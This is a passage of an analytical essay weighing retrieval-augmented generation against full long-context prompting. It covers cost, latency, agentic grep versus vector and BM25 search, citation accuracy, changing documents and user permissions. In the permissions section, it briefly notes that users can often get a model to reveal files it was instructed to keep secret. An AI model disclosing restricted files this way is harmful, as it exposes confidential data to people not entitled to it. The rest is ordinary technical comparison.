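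At Anthropic's prices, full context adds about 10 cents to each question once the cache has been filled. A thousand questions a month would add $100, which is probably less than the cost of paying an engineer to maintain an index. At a million questions a month, the added cost would be $100,000, and paying the engineer would be much cheaper.

Hamilton and colleagues named their paper after the extra expense of full context, which they call the "token tax". Their full-context answers cost 11.8 cents on average and their retrieval answers 0.45 cents, a 26-fold difference. But they calculated this at full price for every token, although they sent the same manuals in the same order each time, which is ideal for caching. With a 90% discount on cached tokens, the average would fall to about 1.2 cents, less than three times the cost of retrieval. Even without the discount, full context cost only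 about $1.50 for each additional correct answer, which seems cheap for safety questions such as how to stop a lathe.

Supporters of long context also expected prices to fall, but the price of a million tokens on a leading model hasn't fallen. Analytics India Magazine's *The Relevance of RAG in the Era of Long-Context LLMs* (2024) put it at about $7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the price is $8 for Claude Fable 5.2. Customers get more for their money, because the current model is far better and smaller ones cost much less. But a general price cut also makes retrieval cheaper, so the ratio of long-context cost to retrieval cost stays the same.

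A few months after his tweet, Fu recognized a version of this problem in *Challenges in Deploying Long-Context Transformers* (2024). He set the goal of making a million tokens of context as cheap to serve as 4,000, and concluded that better hardware alone wouldn't achieve it.

The main obstacle is the memory needed to store the model's processed form of the text. In Fu's example, a model with 34 billion parameters needs 0.91 gigabytes for 4,000 tokens and 22.8 gigabytes for 100,000. Two 80-gigabyte processors have 92 gigabytes left after loading the model, enough for about 100 users at 4,000 tokens each or four at 100,000. (Fu's paper gives 122 gigabytes, apparently a subtraction error.) Fu proposed compressing the stored text. Anthropic's low price for cached tokens suggests that developers have made progress on this, although companies also set prices for commercial reasons.

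### How long people wait

Kiela's claim that users will give up before a full-context answer arrives was plausible in 2024. Liu waited about 20 seconds for Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer a question about a 160,000-token filing, and more than a minute for an 890,000-token document. Ragie (2025), which sells RAG, cited users who had waited over 30 seconds for Gemini 2.0 Flash to handle 360,000 tokens. But Zilliz gives the same time and length for Gemini 1.5, so Ragie may have been repeating an old figure.

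In Hamilton and colleagues' 2026 test, by contrast, full context was no slower than the better retrieval method, even though the models received about 30 times as much text. The median time to a complete answer was 2.82 seconds with full context and 4.00 seconds with retrieval. The averages were closer, at 4.69 and 5.40 seconds, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including caching and the time that the search takes.

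Caching could make this much difference because most of the extra delay comes before the first word of the answer. Fu calculated that a single 2020-generation Nvidia A100 processor would need at least 14 seconds to process 50,000 tokens, compared with 0.89 seconds for 4,000. Writing a 250-token answer would then take 9.8 seconds with the long input and 8.5 with the short one. Caching the long input would avoid nearly all of the initial 14 seconds.

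Hamilton and colleagues timed complete answers from small models, with inputs of about 250,000 tokens. They didn't measure the time to the first word or compare cached with uncached requests. A larger model with a full million-token window could be much slower, particularly on the first question after the cache expires.

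## Searching agents, citations and changing data

The second argument that RAG is dead is that a model able to look things up for itself doesn't need a fixed retrieval pipeline. Nicolas Bustamante made this argument in "The RAG Obituary" (2025). He founded Fintool, which builds AI agents for professional investors. According to mochi-second-brain's *Nicolas Bustamante*, he moved the company from vector pipelines to agentic search after discussing the idea with a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team. In daily.dev's summary, *The RAG Obituary*, his reasoning is that models can now hold whole documents, so an agent with simple search tools can open them and follow their cross-references, and nobody has to maintain software for splitting, embedding and reranking.

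### How an agent searches

The simplest of these tools is grep, a command from the 1970s that lists every line containing a given word or pattern. An analyst might ask how much a manufacturer owes its pension funds. The agent searches the annual report for "pension" and finds a line in the balance sheet with a figure and a reference to Note 14. It opens Note 14 and reads that the figure leaves out a subsidiary the company is selling. The agent then searches for the subsidiary's name, finds a second pension debt in a passage about the sale, and adds the two. A fixed pipeline searches only once, so it could easily miss the passage about the sale.

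Coding agents made this approach popular. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, finds files by name or keyword and reads the ones it needs, without building an index first. Its creator, Boris Cherny, wrote in a comment quoted by vadim-blog that early versions used "RAG + a local vector db" but that agentic search "generally works better". He added that it was simpler and avoided problems with security, privacy and out-of-date indexes, but he gave no figures in the quoted comment.

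Grep works unusually well on code because a programmer who calls a function has to spell its name exactly, or the program won't run. In ordinary writing, a keyword search can easily miss a passage that makes the same point in different words. It can also miss relevant code. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, gives the example of someone asking where a program handles authentication when the relevant file never contains that word.

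An agent can partly get around this by trying "login" or "session" next and picking up new search terms from what it finds. But each attempt takes time and tokens, and the agent still has to search for a word that the file contains. Vector search, which compares embeddings as a fixed pipeline does, could find the file on the first attempt.

Companies disagree about how much vector search adds to grep. A November 2025 study by Cursor found that using both gave 12.5% higher accuracy on questions about code than grep alone, with the largest gains in projects of more than 1,000 files. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that adding search by meaning to the agent cut task time by 2% with no change in quality. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, said that her team saw no measurable gain from such tools. Vinay Perneti of Augment Code, which indexes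 its customers' code, replied that the benefits appear in large private projects that models haven't seen in training. NeuronFeed's *Augment Code challenges lean AI coding harness approach with semantic retrieval* summarizes both views. All four companies were describing their own products, but GitHub's figure is notably small for an announcement meant to promote the feature.

### Whether looking things up counts as RAG

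Kiela said on O'Reilly Media's podcast that he would still call an agent's searches RAG, because the agent generates the answer and retrieval augments it.

If RAG means finding outside material and giving it to a model, Kiela is clearly right, and some of the people he disagrees with accept this. Cline, another coding agent, has a post explaining why it doesn't index code. A commenter objected that Cline was still doing RAG. A reply on Cline's behalf agreed that it was still doing retrieval, but said its method was different because it follows the links between files instead of comparing embeddings (jeffchuber and nick-baumann).

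The broad definition doesn't help a company decide whether to buy a vector database, and the critics have a better case under the narrow one. hamel.dev's *Q: Is RAG dead?* (2025) points out that the widely shared article declaring RAG dead was about simple vector retrieval for coding agents. In hamel.dev's *Beyond Naive RAG*, Ben Clavié, a researcher at Answer.AI, accepts that this simple kind of search, which many people learned to call RAG in 2023, may be obsolete, but he considers retrieval still relevant. Kiela doesn't defend the simple version either. He told O'Reilly Media that his company used a mixture of search methods to search broadly, followed by a reranker. For someone building a system, the relevant disagreement is therefore whether an agent needs an index and, if so, what kind.

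### Keyword search and vector search compared

*Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon Web Services, compared an agent that had only keyword tools with a fixed pipeline that used vector search. On five small sets of documents, the agent's answers were on average 91% as correct as the pipeline's. On company filings, the kind of material Fintool works with, the agent scored higher, at 30% or 33% (the paper gives both figures) against 24%. Both systems used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, which probably limited the agent more because it had to plan its own searches.

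With a newer model, keyword tools can clearly outperform vector search. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 830 difficult research questions and a collection of about 100,000 documents. One agent used vector search and the other used grep and similar commands. The command agent got 80.0% right and cost $1,016 for the whole test, compared with 69.0% and $1,440 for the vector search agent.

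The vector-search agent often failed after it had found the right material. The agent with commands correctly answered 176 questions that the vector-search agent did not. For 142 of these, the vector-search agent had found at least one relevant document, and for 59 it had found every relevant document. The agent with commands could search inside a document for an exact name or date and read the surrounding lines, while the vector-search agent mostly saw the snippets its search tool returned. An agent that found documents with vector search and then used grep inside them might have done better than either.

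Results like these also depend on the software that runs the agent. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories, using ten combinations of model and agent software. Grep beat vector search in all ten when the software put the search results straight into the context window. When the software saved the results to a file for the agent to open, vector search won in five of the ten. That change alone lowered the grep score of GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex from 93.1% to 55.2%.

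A second experiment in the same paper casts doubt on grep's win in every comparison. Vector search won five of nine combinations with the full chat histories and apparently the same way of delivering results. Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code scored 94.0% with grep, up from 76.7% in the first experiment. In the researchers' own agent software, even the "grep-only" runs began with 15 results from vector search. The paper is therefore weak evidence for grep, though it gives good reason to think that the choice of agent software can matter as much as the search method.

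This leaves open what happens in a large company archive. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked the same 500 questions of collections ranging from 1,144 to 511,959 documents, all from a fictional company. Every collection contained the documents needed for the answers, along with misleading near matches, so only the amount of other material changed.

The researchers compared an agent that used file tools with two systems that each searched once and gave the model the top five pieces of text. One system used vector search. The other used BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks text by how often it contains the question's words, giving rare words more weight. BM25 needs an index of words but no embeddings. The scores below, out of 100, combine correctness and completeness.

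| Documents | Tokens | Agent with file tools | BM25 | Vector search |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,144 | 1.7 million | 77.4 | 74.7 | 58.1 |
| 6,980 | 8.5 million | 69.9 | 70.1 | 51.0 |
| 21,614 | 25.6 million | 62.6 | 64.9 | 44.2 |
| 131,876 | 154.7 million | 50.9 | 55.2 | 36.0 |
| 511,959 | 600.8 million | 30.7 | 50.5 | 29.9 |

The agent's small lead disappears at around 10 million tokens, about ten times the standard context window. Its keyword tool returned at most 30 matching files, unranked by relevance, and a common word can match thousands of files in a collection of half a million. In the full collection, the agent found a relevant document for only 39% of 150 sampled questions, while BM25 found one for 72%. The agent also used about 895,000 tokens per question, nearly enough to fill a million-token window. Li and colleagues also saw their agent's accuracy fall by 13.6 percentage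 points when they doubled the collection to 200,000 documents. At 400,000 documents, it was 37.5%.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the agent's file tools with BM25 search. On the same 150 questions and the full collection, this agent scored 69.4, compared with 54.8 for BM25 alone and 36.9 for the agent with file tools. It used about 101,000 tokens per question, compared with 5,800 for a single BM25 search, but that was a ninth of what the original agent used. Bustamante seems to be right that a model does better when it can search repeatedly than when it searches once. But in a large archive the agent still needs an index that ranks the whole collection, which supports Kiela's view.

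The test is less conclusive about vector search because the embedding model was small, there was no reranker, and business questions often contain exact names, which favour keyword search. The researchers also reworded the questions to check whether wording affected the result. On the smallest collection, the agent then scored 73.3, BM25 63.9 and vector search 51.8. They tested reworded questions only on collections of up to 2,254 documents, so vector search might do relatively better on such questions in a large collection.

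### Whether a citation needs a search

In some work, an answer is useless without its source. Sphere, which automates tax compliance, has to support every conclusion with the correct legal citation, as its head of engineering, Alex Bowcut, explained in a June 2026 episode of the TWIML podcast. In his post, Kiela lists such citations among the benefits of RAG.

To cite a passage, a model needs the text in its context window and a label for it. Search is only one way to put the text there. Anthropic's citations feature, introduced in January 2025, works with whole documents. It splits each document into sentences, and Claude's answer includes pointers to particular ones. The pointers always lead to real text in the supplied documents, but that text may not support the claim.

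Early long-context models were bad at citing their sources. In *Summary of a Haystack* (2024), Laban, Fabbri and colleagues gave models about 100 documents on a topic and asked for a summary that cited the documents behind each point. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored below 20% when given all the documents, compared with an estimated 56% for people. With retrieval, models tended to cite better but leave out more of the points. Those models are more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models cite from a full context window.

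Retrieval doesn't guarantee sound citations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools all retrieved real legal documents, but between 17% and 33% of their answers contained false statements or cited sources that didn't support them. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Kevin Wu and colleagues checked medical answers and found that about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited.

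The studies of agents found similar problems. Subramanian and colleagues measured how well each answer agreed with the text the system had retrieved. Agreement averaged 83% for the fixed pipeline and 79% for the keyword agent. Wang and colleagues included 20 questions that the collection couldn't answer. The systems that searched once usually declined to answer these, while the agent with file tools sometimes answered without evidence. An agent that keeps searching probably has more chances to find text that only resembles an answer.

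Retrieval makes an answer easier to check. If the model received five passages, a reviewer can read them all and see whether any supports the claim. With 900,000 tokens in the context window, the reviewer can check the cited sentence but can't easily tell whether another page contradicts it, though a search could also have missed that page. Attribution therefore needs an outside source with text that people can inspect, but a small source can go into the context window without any search.

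### When documents change

If a company corrects one 2,000-token document in its 900,000-token collection, a retrieval system splits and embeds only that document again, then replaces its old embeddings in the index. This costs less than a hundredth of a cent at the 2 cents per million tokens that Hamilton and colleagues paid for embeddings.

When a document in a cached full context changes, the provider has to reprocess it and everything after it. If that document comes first, the next question to GPT-6 Astra costs $22.50 instead of $1.80. A company can reduce this cost by putting the files that change most often at the end, but this helps less when many files change every day.

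An index can also be out of date, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for not using one in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* describes indexes that lag behind a busy engineering team by hours or even weeks, so a search returns a function that someone has since renamed or deleted. An agent that searches the files themselves always sees the current version. This argument is much stronger for code that thousands of engineers are editing than for a staff handbook that changes twice a year.

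Agents can also use an index without trusting it completely. akitaonrails, writing about leaked details of Claude Code's design, describes a memory feature that treats stored notes as hints the model must verify. The same approach would work with a document index. The agent could use the index to find a likely file, then open the live version before answering.

Up-to-date answers require only an outside data store that someone keeps current. Search becomes worthwhile when the collection is too large, or changes too often, to reprocess after every edit.

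### When users have different permissions

A company's salary records and legal advice may sit in the same archive as its holiday policy. Each time someone asks a question, a retrieval system can check which documents that person may read. Each piece of text in the index is labelled with the groups allowed to see the original document. The system looks up the user's groups, excludes the pieces they aren't allowed to see, and ranks the rest. If it selected the ten best pieces first and applied the permissions afterwards, all ten might be excluded, and the model would receive nothing.

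The labels are copied from another system's permissions, so they can go out of date just as the text can. If an employee leaves a project and the index still lists them as a member, they can keep getting answers from the project's files. An agent that searches with the employee's account avoids this, because the file system checks the current permissions whenever the agent tries to open a file. Claude Code works with files kept on the user's own computer, which also avoids uploading an index of them to a server.

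The full-context approach needs a separate context for each set of permissions, because users can often get a model to reveal files it was instructed to keep secret. If employees can belong to any combination of ten groups, there could be up to 1,024 contexts. Putting the files that everyone may read at the beginning lets all users share that part of the cache, but each combination still needs its own version of the rest.

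Access control requires selecting documents by permission, which is much simpler than finding the ones relevant to a question. A small company with two or three access levels could give the model every file the user is allowed to read, without building a search system.
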